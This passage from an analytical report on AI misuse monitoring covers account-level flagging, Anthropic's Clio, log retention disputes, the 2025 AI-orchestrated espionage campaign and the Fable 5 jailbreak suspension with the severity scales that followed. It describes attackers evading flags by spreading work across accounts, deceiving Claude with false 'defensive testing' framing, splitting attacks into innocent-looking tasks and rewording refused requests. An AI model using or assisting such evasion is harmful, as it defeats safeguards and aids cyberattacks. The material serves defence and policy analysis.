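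A fixed limit on flags is also unfair to heavy users. A business that sends 10,000 harmless requests a month has an 88% chance of reaching three flags if its requests are flagged at the ordinary rate of 0.05%. Operators should compare the number of flags with the number of requests.

Attackers can defeat the count by spreading their exchanges across several accounts. If the attacker in the table divides his 200 exchanges equally among 20 accounts, each account has only about a 1% chance of reaching three flags, and the chance that any of them does is about one in five. He still produces about ten flags in total, so if the operator can link the accounts, the chance of reaching three flags returns to 99.7%. Shared payment cards, network addresses and wording can suggest that accounts belong to the same person, but none of them proves it. A whole university may use one network address, and thousands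 of strangers may copy the same prompt from a website.

### What to store and what to examine first

To reconstruct an attack, the operator needs the prompt and response, any files or tool results that the model read, the time, and the account or API key. It also needs the versions of the model and classifier, the classifier's scores, and a record of what the service did. Scores just below the threshold are worth keeping because 50 of them on one account may be stronger evidence of an attack than a single flag.

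Operators can find some patterns without reading the text of conversations, which is the most sensitive part of a log. Request times and the amounts of text going in and out can show that work is automated, but they rarely show its purpose.

Staff can't read everything the classifiers flag. At 5,000 flags a day and two minutes per flag, reading them would take about 21 people working eight hours each. Software therefore has to group flags by account and rank the accounts.

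*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains how Anthropic ranks cyber attackers. Anthropic scores each one from 0 to 100 by adding points for who the actor seems to be, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Conventional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the total zero. With addition, a case can still score when one factor is zero. The operator should hear about a beginner who accidentally gets a model to write a self-spreading exploit, even though the beginner has no malicious intent, and about a criminal who has finished a piece of malware, even if it has no known victim.

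Guru and colleagues applied the score to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards had found some of the accounts and investigators others. The share scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

The researchers also found that counting attack techniques was a poor way to identify the most dangerous actors. The median account used 16 techniques from a standard catalogue. The espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 had the maximum risk score but used only 30, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had built software that made the model carry out the stages of an attack one after another. An operator that ranks accounts by the variety of their forbidden requests could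 easily place such a group in the middle.

The study included only people who had already been judged guilty, so it can't show how many honest penetration testers would get the same scores. An operator should test any scoring system on a sample of ordinary accounts before using it to decide whom to investigate.

Smaller operators can build something simpler. For their platform for medical students, Nguyen and colleagues trained small language models to rate each prompt for professionalism, medical relevance, ethics and distraction from the task. A second classifier used the four ratings to decide whether the prompt was a jailbreak attempt. A reviewer can see which rating caused a flag, so mistakes are easier to correct. But the method judges prompts one at a time, except where a rating draws on earlier messages, and the researchers recommend studying how risk develops over a dialogue.

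### Summaries that hide the individual

Ranking accounts by flags can't reveal a kind of misuse that no classifier was trained to detect. To look for it, an operator needs an overview of what users are doing, preferably without employees reading their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this, in which the company's own AI models read the conversations.

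Claude first extracts features of each conversation, such as its subject, and writes a short summary that should leave out private details. Software then groups similar summaries into clusters. Claude gives each cluster a title and description and arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Willison (2024) explained in *Clio* that the aim is to remove identifying details long before any person reads the results. Clio also drops clusters that come from too few people, because a rare subject could identify someone even without a name.

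Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports an example from September 2024, when the company identified a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to write spam meant to influence search engines. The pattern across the accounts broke the rules even though no single conversation did, and Anthropic removed the network.

Clio's minimum cluster size protects privacy but also limits detection. One person working alone on a weapon would be unlikely to form a cluster, however dangerous the questions. Clio is therefore better at finding popular jailbreaks and coordinated abuse than at finding a careful individual.

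Clio's privacy protection depends on what it is used for. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic promises to anonymise and aggregate data automatically when it uses Clio for research or to study overall usage. But to ban a network of spammers, someone has to trace a cluster of conversations back to the accounts. An operator that uses the same tool for research and enforcement should have separate rules for each, and tell its users which rules apply to each use.

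### Review, warnings, bans and referrals

A person should normally read the relevant conversations before the operator takes serious action against an account. A reviewer can recognise a novelist or a biology teacher, and can also notice when a series of polite questions amounts to a weapons project. Even specialists can't always tell whether research is meant to cause harm, because the same virus experiment may help develop a vaccine or make the virus more dangerous, and the scientists themselves may not know what their sponsors intend. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse.

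For the most common cases, a warning is probably enough. In the British survey described earlier, two-thirds of the people whose requests a chatbot had refused tried again, often for fun. Banning them would lose the operator many customers and stop very few crimes. But a warning, like a refusal, alerts a serious attacker, so it is a poor choice while investigators are still looking for his other accounts.

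If an operator bans the first account it finds from an attacker who has several, he may abandon the others before anyone can link them to him, but waiting lets him continue the attack. Waiting to find the other accounts is hard to justify when people could be hurt soon.

Banned users often regain access. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request led investigators to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned all the accounts it could associate with the platform and worked with partners to take down the networks it used. The platform's operator had access again within days. Within weeks, he was using consumer subscriptions under new identities and had changed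 his software to send biology questions to more permissive models.

A ban can also punish the wrong person. Criminals steal API keys, the codes that identify paying customers, and use them to send their own requests. One French-speaking activist used stolen keys for a month, mixing his traffic with the owners' traffic. When a key is stolen, the operator should cancel it and tell the owner, who may not know about the theft. Account holders also need a way to appeal, since even a good account-level system will wrongly flag some people.

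Anthropic reports sharing intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", without specifying a threshold for referral. It withheld the names of the scientists in its biology cases because it did not claim they meant harm, and publicity could endanger them. A report to the police can have much worse consequences than a ban, so it should require stronger evidence, or a threat so urgent that waiting for it would be reckless.

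### The espionage campaign of 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-documented failure and recovery of this kind. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity on Claude Code and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

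The attackers deceived Claude with false framing, presenting the work as defensive testing by a legitimate cybersecurity company. They also applied a form of request splitting to actions instead of words, breaking the work into small technical tasks that each looked innocent. Their own software tracked the whole operation, chose the next task and collected the results, so Claude never received the full context.

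People chose the targets and approved the important steps, perhaps four to six times per campaign. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. It searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator for two to ten minutes. At its peak, the system made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first published the figure as thousands per second, and corrected it the next day.)

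The deception held long enough for the attackers to launch the campaign, but according to Anthropic, their sustained activity eventually gave them away. A company may well hire a tester to break into its network, but it is much less plausible that one tester would work on dozens of companies and government agencies at once, faster than any person could. Anthropic hasn't said exactly what triggered the detection. Its investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them and notifying victims and authorities. They used Claude to analyse the large amount of data involved.

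Anthropic detected the campaign too late for some victims. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer operations. Those teams would not have needed Claude to stay inside the networks. Anthropic gives no start date, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. Claude's mistakes partly protected the victims, since its output sometimes included passwords that didn't work or public information presented as secret.

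Anthropic later improved its cyber classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. The case supports account-level monitoring, because the evidence was in the combination of tasks. It also shows that monitoring can't replace blocking, since some of the harm may be done by the time a pattern is large enough to recognise.

### Other cases in companies' threat reports

Operators publish reports on misuse they have caught. These reports are useful, but they omit attackers nobody noticed and include only the cases the operator considers most notable. Many of the users in them also needed no jailbreak, because the model answered requests that looked legitimate.

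The cases from 2025 include both skilled and unskilled offenders. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) covers large-scale extortion with Claude Code, North Korean job fraud, and the sale of ransomware by a criminal with only basic coding skills. In a June 2025 report, OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware developer who registered accounts with temporary email addresses. He used each account for a single conversation that slightly improved his code, then abandoned the account, so counting flags by account would have been almost useless against him.

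Google reported in November 2025 that its Gemini model had refused to help a China-linked user attack a system. The user then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, got useful information, and reused the excuse for later requests. Once an investigator has noticed an excuse like this, it is easy to find other uses of it in a log.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers December 2025 to August 2026. In several of its cases, little was visible in a single exchange, and much had happened before Anthropic acted.

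| Case | Why single exchanges revealed little | What had happened before the bans |
|---|---|---|
| Guided weapons group in Yemen | The group hid its purpose and split the work over sessions | It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
| French-speaking activist | His requests were mixed with those of the stolen keys' owners | He took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions |
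| Network of fake dating apps | Its instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion chatbot | At least 25,000 people talked to its invented characters in two weeks |
| Bird flu researcher | Much of the work was study planning and data analysis | The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks |

The safeguards blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests. The biology classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models also blocked the bird flu researcher's work, so the researcher had to use weaker ones. But within hours of its failed launch, the Yemeni group was asking Claude what had gone wrong, and the group had already built simulation tools that would keep working after a ban.

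Many people may also share one account. Anthropic traced one account to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The resale network was a good reason to ban the account, but a risk score for the account would have combined that customer's virology work with everyone else's requests.

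The largest networks in the report belonged to companies copying Claude's abilities into their own models. One, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Per-account limits do little against an organisation that can open thousands of accounts, unless the operator also makes new accounts harder to get.

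### Thirty days of other people's conversations

Many businesses have contracts for zero data retention, under which the operator doesn't keep prompts or responses after it has processed a request. At OpenAI, such a contract also keeps the customer's content out of the logs used to monitor abuse, according to OpenAI's developer documentation. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but the operator can't later compare it with other requests.

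Anthropic decided that keeping no record of conversations was too risky for its strongest models. From 9 June 2026, it required all organisations using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, even if they had zero-retention agreements or used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

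By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained business conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. The company says it doesn't use the data for training.

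Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic may keep flagged inputs for up to two years. If those flags are nearly as unreliable as flags on single exchanges, most of the text Anthropic keeps longest will come from people who did nothing wrong. An operator could reduce this problem by deleting flagged text as soon as a reviewer clears it.

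Customers objected strongly. Microsoft told its employees not to use Fable 5 while selling its own customers access to the model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned that the rule overrode contracts that companies had negotiated, and that they could not opt out. Banks, hospitals and law firms have legal duties to control who sees their clients' information, so they may be unable to accept the rule even if they agree with the security case for it.

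Forrester also noted that the 30-day period matched one in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and suggested that safety monitoring and government visibility were now closely related. The match is weak evidence for this, since the order concerned access to models rather than customers' conversations. The broader worry is still reasonable, because courts and governments can demand data a company has stored.

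An operator may promise to delete conversations after 30 days, but a court can order it to keep them. In May 2025, a US judge in the copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. The publishers thought the logs might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. OpenAI fought the order, arguing that it threatened users' privacy. Customers with zero-retention agreements were exempt, so those agreements protected them in practice. The duty to preserve new logs ended that September.

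The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets a company keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. Preventing serious misuse can be a legitimate purpose, but the operator still has to show that it needs the data and that the intrusion is proportionate. It should be able to explain why it keeps logs for 30 days rather than 10 or 90. Anthropic's cases support keeping logs for weeks, since several operations lasted that long, but in its public explanation of the rule the company doesn't compare how many attacks it would find with different retention periods.

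Anthropic's best argument for retention is that attackers look for services that don't keep records. The platform in the chikungunya case sent its customers' requests through a zero-retention service to hide their content. Investigators learned about it partly because its developers did some of their own work through other accounts. After the bans, its users still reached Claude through companies with zero-retention agreements. The case is good evidence that a blanket exemption will attract some of the people an operator most wants to find, though it doesn't prove that every bank needs monitoring.

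### Monitoring without holding the logs

By August 2026, both companies were looking for a compromise. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its existing zero-retention safeguards checked each interaction separately, but some serious risks appeared only across several. The company previewed a system, Private Safety Processing, to find such patterns. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the prompts or responses behind it. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

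Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* notes one exception to zero retention, under which OpenAI may keep images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement, which the company designed with more than 100 customers. The customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyber or biological misuse and stolen credentials, then sends its flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them. No Anthropic employee has to read the text.

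Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, presented this as a retreat after pressure from businesses, but it was only a partial one. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed a default retention period of 30 days. Eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications until the new system was ready, and Anthropic could withdraw this permission if they misused it.

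These systems should work well when the customer is honest and the attacker is an employee or someone with a stolen key. The customer's security team knows its own staff and can tell a planned penetration test from a real attack much more easily than Anthropic can. The systems work badly when the customer is the attacker, because the attacker then receives the warning. A reseller that profits from suspicious users also has little reason to act on flags.

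OpenAI's signal has a different weakness, because the company has to trust either the software or the customer's explanation if it can't read the text behind a warning. An operator that gives up access to the logs therefore has to be much more careful about which businesses it accepts, and it should state in its contracts what happens when a customer ignores repeated warnings.

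## Responding to a jailbreak found after launch

An operator may learn of a jailbreak from a user, a researcher, a rival company or its own logs. Its staff then have to check that the jailbreak is real, judge how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, and fix it without blocking too many honest users. In June 2026, Anthropic's most capable public model went offline for 19 days because of a disagreement about how dangerous one jailbreak was.

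### From the first report to the retest

A useful jailbreak report contains the full prompts and responses, the time, and the model version. A screenshot is weak evidence, because anyone can edit one and the answer in it may be wrong. Some people claim to have a universal jailbreak but won't share it. The operator can test the claim by sending them a few new questions and grading the answers they return, but it can't start on a fix without the method.

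Staff then try to reproduce the jailbreak on the live service with its classifiers running, since a prompt that works on the bare model may fail there. A model's output varies from run to run, so one failed attempt isn't enough to dismiss a report. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, the chance that five attempts all fail is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

and it takes 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

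Once staff get the jailbreak to work, they give the same task to weaker models and ordinary software. If these do just as well, the jailbreak adds little to the danger, although it still reveals a gap in the defences. Strong and weak models do equally well on easy tasks, so staff should also try the jailbreak on tasks that only the strong model can do.

The comparison largely determines the severity rating, which determines how quickly the operator has to act. In the worst cases, the operator should limit the damage before finishing the analysis, perhaps by lowering a threshold or turning off a feature. Anthropic promises to begin preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak, such as one that somebody is using to devastate power grids or banks. Staff should also search the logs for earlier uses of the technique, because the person who reported it may not have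 been the first to find it.

After patching the weakness, the operator retests the service with the original prompts, rewritten versions of them, and a sample of ordinary conversations. It then tells the person who reported the jailbreak, any known victims, and customers whose work the patch will interrupt. If the technique works on other companies' models, those companies need to know too.

### The suspension of Fable 5

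Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within three days researchers at Amazon got it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive raised the finding with the Treasury secretary, according to press reports relayed in The Executive Brief's *Andy Jassy tipped Scott Bessent, and Howard Lutnick pulled Anthropic’s frontier models*. The Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then imposed export controls.

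Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

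Anthropic objected the same day. It said the letter contained no specific concerns and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The company argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier models from reaching the public, because every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law with technical grounds for each decision.

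For the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

More than a hundred security specialists had asked Washington to reverse the restrictions, according to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*. One of them, the bug bounty pioneer Katie Moussouris, warned that the order hurt defenders more than attackers because it didn't cover Chinese or open-weight models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July. That count probably includes work with an earlier Mythos model that the order didn't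 cover, so it doesn't show how much the suspension hampered their work.

### Where the accounts conflict

Moussouris says she is the only outside expert to have read the report behind the order, and she denies there was a jailbreak. According to Techzine, the researchers gave the model code with known flaws and asked for a security review, which it refused to do. They then asked it to fix the code, and it did. After a few more steps, it also wrote test scripts. Moussouris considers all of this standard defensive work.

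Whether it was a jailbreak depends on what Anthropic meant to forbid. Its rules allow users to fix flaws that somebody has already identified, which supports Moussouris. But the model had just refused to review the same code, and the researchers got much of what they had asked for by rewording the request. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so a classifier will struggle to block requests to find flaws while allowing requests to fix them.

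The accounts also differ on how far the model went. On 12 June, Anthropic described only the discovery of a few minor vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it disclosed that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which may be what Moussouris calls a test script. Anthropic said the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, yet the rules it published soon afterwards put exploit development in a category it wanted to block. Both descriptions may be reasonable, because a short demonstration that a known flaw is real is much less dangerous than a finished attack, but the rules don't clearly separate the two.

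Outsiders know the government's reasoning mainly from Anthropic and the press, and even CAISI's favourable opinion of the safeguards comes from Anthropic's post. An official confirmed the order, and Lutnick confirmed on X that the government had lifted it, according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*. Paubox also states that Amazon published its own report, which is hard to reconcile with Moussouris's claim that she alone had read it.

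Anthropic's best evidence that the government overreacted is its comparison with weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

This is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but those flaws were simple. They couldn't show what Fable 5 would have found in code with a flaw that only it could detect, which is the more important question. If the same request had worked there, it would have unlocked the ability that Anthropic built the safeguards to restrict. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability. That may well be right, but its public account describes no test on harder code.

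### What the new classifier changed

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few responses that get through may contain some information but not enough to help an attacker. The classifier also wrongly flags more routine coding and debugging requests than before. If a service handled a million coding requests a day and a patch wrongly flagged one more in every thousand, it would interrupt 1,000 more harmless requests daily, probably far more than the number of attacks it would stop.

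The patch may have done little to hinder attackers. When the new classifier flags a request, the service passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities. Opus has its own safeguards, but if Anthropic is right, the classifier blocked very little that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. Its main benefit was probably helping to end the suspension.

By October, Anthropic described finding vulnerabilities in source code the user owns as an acceptable use of its generally available models, which is close to what the Amazon researchers had done. The models still blocked more serious work unless Anthropic had approved the user. The company tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. The standard safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The settings for approved defenders blocked 46 attempts at some point, and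 the other four succeeded. The settings for approved penetration testers blocked none, and the model completed 34.

Some independent evidence suggests that Fable 5's defences were strong after its return. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, measured what it would cost to jailbreak four models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300. A model that withstands such a test can still be broken. Less than a week later, FAR.AI's chief executive cited a universal jailbreak that had made Sol help with cyberattacks.

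### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic had called the Amazon finding minor, while the government had treated it as grounds for an export ban. They had no shared scale for rating its severity. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of one, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

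| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker well beyond existing tools, up to the level of a domain expert | Other tools can do the same, or an expert has to sort good output from bad |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker who has the technique needs little effort or skill with language models | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
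| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

The rater adds the four scores to get a provisional level, unless capability gain is zero, in which case the rater stops and assigns CJS-0. The rater can raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a weakness that will take a long time to fix and a jailbreak that becomes more dangerous when combined with others.

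Anthropic illustrates the scale with a hypothetical jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In December 2021, the capability gain would be large because Anthropic assumes nothing else could find the flaw then. If the technique finds only this flaw, it scores zero for breadth, but the rater can still raise the level because one new critical flaw in such common software is serious enough by itself.

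If somebody uses the same jailbreak today, it rates CJS-0, even if the technique is public and works on the first try. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same output no longer gives an attacker any new capability.

Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0 for anyone who accepts Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. The request was simple to make and probably easy to discover, but its scores for ease wouldn't count. Someone who suspected that the request would also work on harder code might give it a much higher level. Using the scale in June would not have settled the dispute, but it would have focused the argument on a question the two sides could test.

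Adding the scores can also produce an odd ranking. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. A well-known trick that gives beginners slight help with many tasks could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13, while a secret, difficult technique that gives experts dangerous new help with a few tasks could score 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. An operator worried about a hostile state should probably fix the secret technique first. The rater could raise that technique's level to correct the ranking, but a good formula would make this unnecessary.

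### Who sets the baseline

The draft compares a jailbreak with the tools attackers already have, but doesn't specify who decides which tools count. Five of the eight models in Anthropic's test of the exploit demonstration were Anthropic's own. The comparison is still fair, since an attacker could use those models. But a company that releases a capable model with light safeguards also makes later jailbreaks of its stronger models look less severe.

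If an attacker can jailbreak a competitor's weakly protected model for $300, its abilities arguably count as an existing tool, which also lowers the rating of every jailbreak that unlocks the same abilities elsewhere. The lower rating accurately reflects the attacker's options, but it gives each developer an excuse to wait for the others to strengthen their safeguards. A rating should at least include its date and the list of tools used for comparison, so that others can challenge it.

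Developers also have a reason to underrate their own flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. In his experience, developers listen to reports but dispute how severe the flaws are and decide for themselves when to fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish its rules for rating severity and let an independent expert hear appeals.

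Outsiders, like the developer, have an interest in how severe a jailbreak is rated. A bounty hunter earns more from a higher rating, and an official may want to be seen acting. The developer has evidence that others lack, including the logs and the model without its safeguards. It would make sense for the developer to supply the evidence and for someone else to assign the severity level, at least when a finding might be high or critical.

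Another weakness is the score of zero for a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Other people can still find the same jailbreak, and a request as simple as asking a model to fix some code would surely have occurred to some of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that, for ordinary software flaws, Anthropic no longer considers it unlikely that others will independently find the same flaw.

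### The industry's revised scale

By early November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, had released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware called it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on it in the meantime.

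The four axes are nearly the same, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure how serious a technique is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely it is to cause trouble. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it leaves the model about as good at cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards, and the top score for scope if it works, without redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of attack.

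The main improvement is that capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the remaining scores. A famous trick that barely helps beginners should therefore no longer outrank a secret technique that greatly helps experts. The Forum also states that a jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, and that the operator's ordinary policies should deal with it.

The baseline still includes black-market services and other models with weaker safeguards. It also still changes over time, so a zero in 2026 may not mean the same as a zero in 2028. An operator can't conclude from a yearly fall in critical jailbreaks that its defences are improving, because the number would fall even if it fixed nothing while public tools caught up.

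Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares jailbreaks with software vulnerabilities, which the security industry has long scored using a common system called CVSS. It argues that organisations need a standard way to discuss the severity of problems nobody can fully eliminate. According to Kumari's *Explained*, Microsoft puts more weight on an incident's consequences, such as unauthorised access to data. An operator needs both kinds of rating, because a jailbreak that adds almost nothing to what public tools can do can still be part of a serious crime.

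Both scales cover only cybersecurity. An operator responding to a jailbreak for biological weapons has to use its own rules or ask specialists, and it is much harder to test what the output would let somebody do than it is in cybersecurity.

### Patching from a few examples

The quickest patch blocks the exact prompt in the report, but an attacker can reword it. Training a classifier on many variations of the prompt works better. Alwin Peng and colleagues tested this in *Rapid Response* (2024). They had a language model write many jailbreaks similar to a known example, then trained a classifier on them. With one example of each technique, their best method cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of less similar variants by a factor of more than 15.

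The gap between those factors matters more than it might seem. Suppose a jailbreak originally worked 60% of the time. The patch would reduce that to 0.25% for similar attacks and 4% for the less familiar variants. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten of those variants would succeed with probability

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34

or about a third of the time, compared with 2.5% for ten similar attacks. The retest therefore needs variants that staff kept out of the training data, preferably written by people who didn't build the patch. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for Fable 5 applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report, so it may overstate the protection against rewritten versions.

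Newer results also suggest that operators can patch quickly but have to keep doing it. Sangfor, for example, retrains its small classifier within a day each time a new threat appears. Google is more pessimistic about jailbreaks in general, saying that fixing them requires long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They are probably right that an operator can stop a known class quickly, but Google is probably right that this leaves the underlying weakness in place.

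Patches can also accumulate. If each one wrongly blocks another 0.01% of traffic, 20 of them will wrongly block 0.2%, which is four times the total flag rate of Anthropic's probe-based system. An operator should occasionally retrain the classifier on all the attacks and many harmless examples, then remove the patches it no longer needs.

### Where people can report a jailbreak

In August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both took reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons through bounty programmes, which people could join only if the company accepted them and they signed a non-disclosure agreement. Participants in Anthropic's programme needed permission to discuss even resolved jailbreaks outside it. The agreements also didn't make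 clear whether participants could warn another company whose model had the same weakness.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open, though it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the pressure on Anthropic after the suspension and want a similar channel for biology and other subjects.

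Google, Meta and xAI offered less, excluding jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google directed people to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe a method and don't confirm receipt. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included partly redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

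Fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence. If a developer acknowledges a report, a victim's lawyers could later use that record to show that it knew of the danger. But a researcher frustrated at being ignored may publish or sell the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, rate them, notify every affected developer and allow publication after a limited period. They model it on CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released a tool that sends reports about AI into the same process.

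An operator can patch a hosted chatbot for all its users at once, so it should need less time to fix a jailbreak than a software company needs to fix a flaw when customers install updates themselves. But publishing the details may help people attack other models, including open-weight ones that nobody can withdraw. A sensible compromise is for researchers to publish that a jailbreak exists, how severe it is and how long the company took to fix it, but hold back the prompts for longer.

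A complaint from December 2026 shows why it matters to retest a reported jailbreak and reply to the person who reported it. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a security researcher worked with staff from the Carnegie Mellon centre and found seven jailbreak methods for language models, two of which worked on Claude. Anthropic marked his reports as resolved. Months later, he retried one of the methods, and he says exactly the same prompts still worked. He also says the company didn't answer his messages.

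This is one man's account, relayed by a Greek news site, and it isn't clear which safeguards applied to the requests he tested. "Resolved" may have meant only that Anthropic had closed his report. An operator can avoid that confusion by telling the person who reported the fault whether it has fixed it, decided not to fix it or failed to reproduce it. If it claims a fix, it should keep the original prompts in its automated tests to detect whether a later update undoes the fix.

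Anthropic has stricter expectations of other companies. From January 2027, it plans to give software vendors 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws that its models find, before it publishes them. The deadline doesn't generally apply to flaws that outside researchers report to Anthropic. Jailbreaks can be harder to fix than ordinary bugs, but since Anthropic sets deadlines for others, it could at least publish how long its own fixes take.

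### Duties to tell governments

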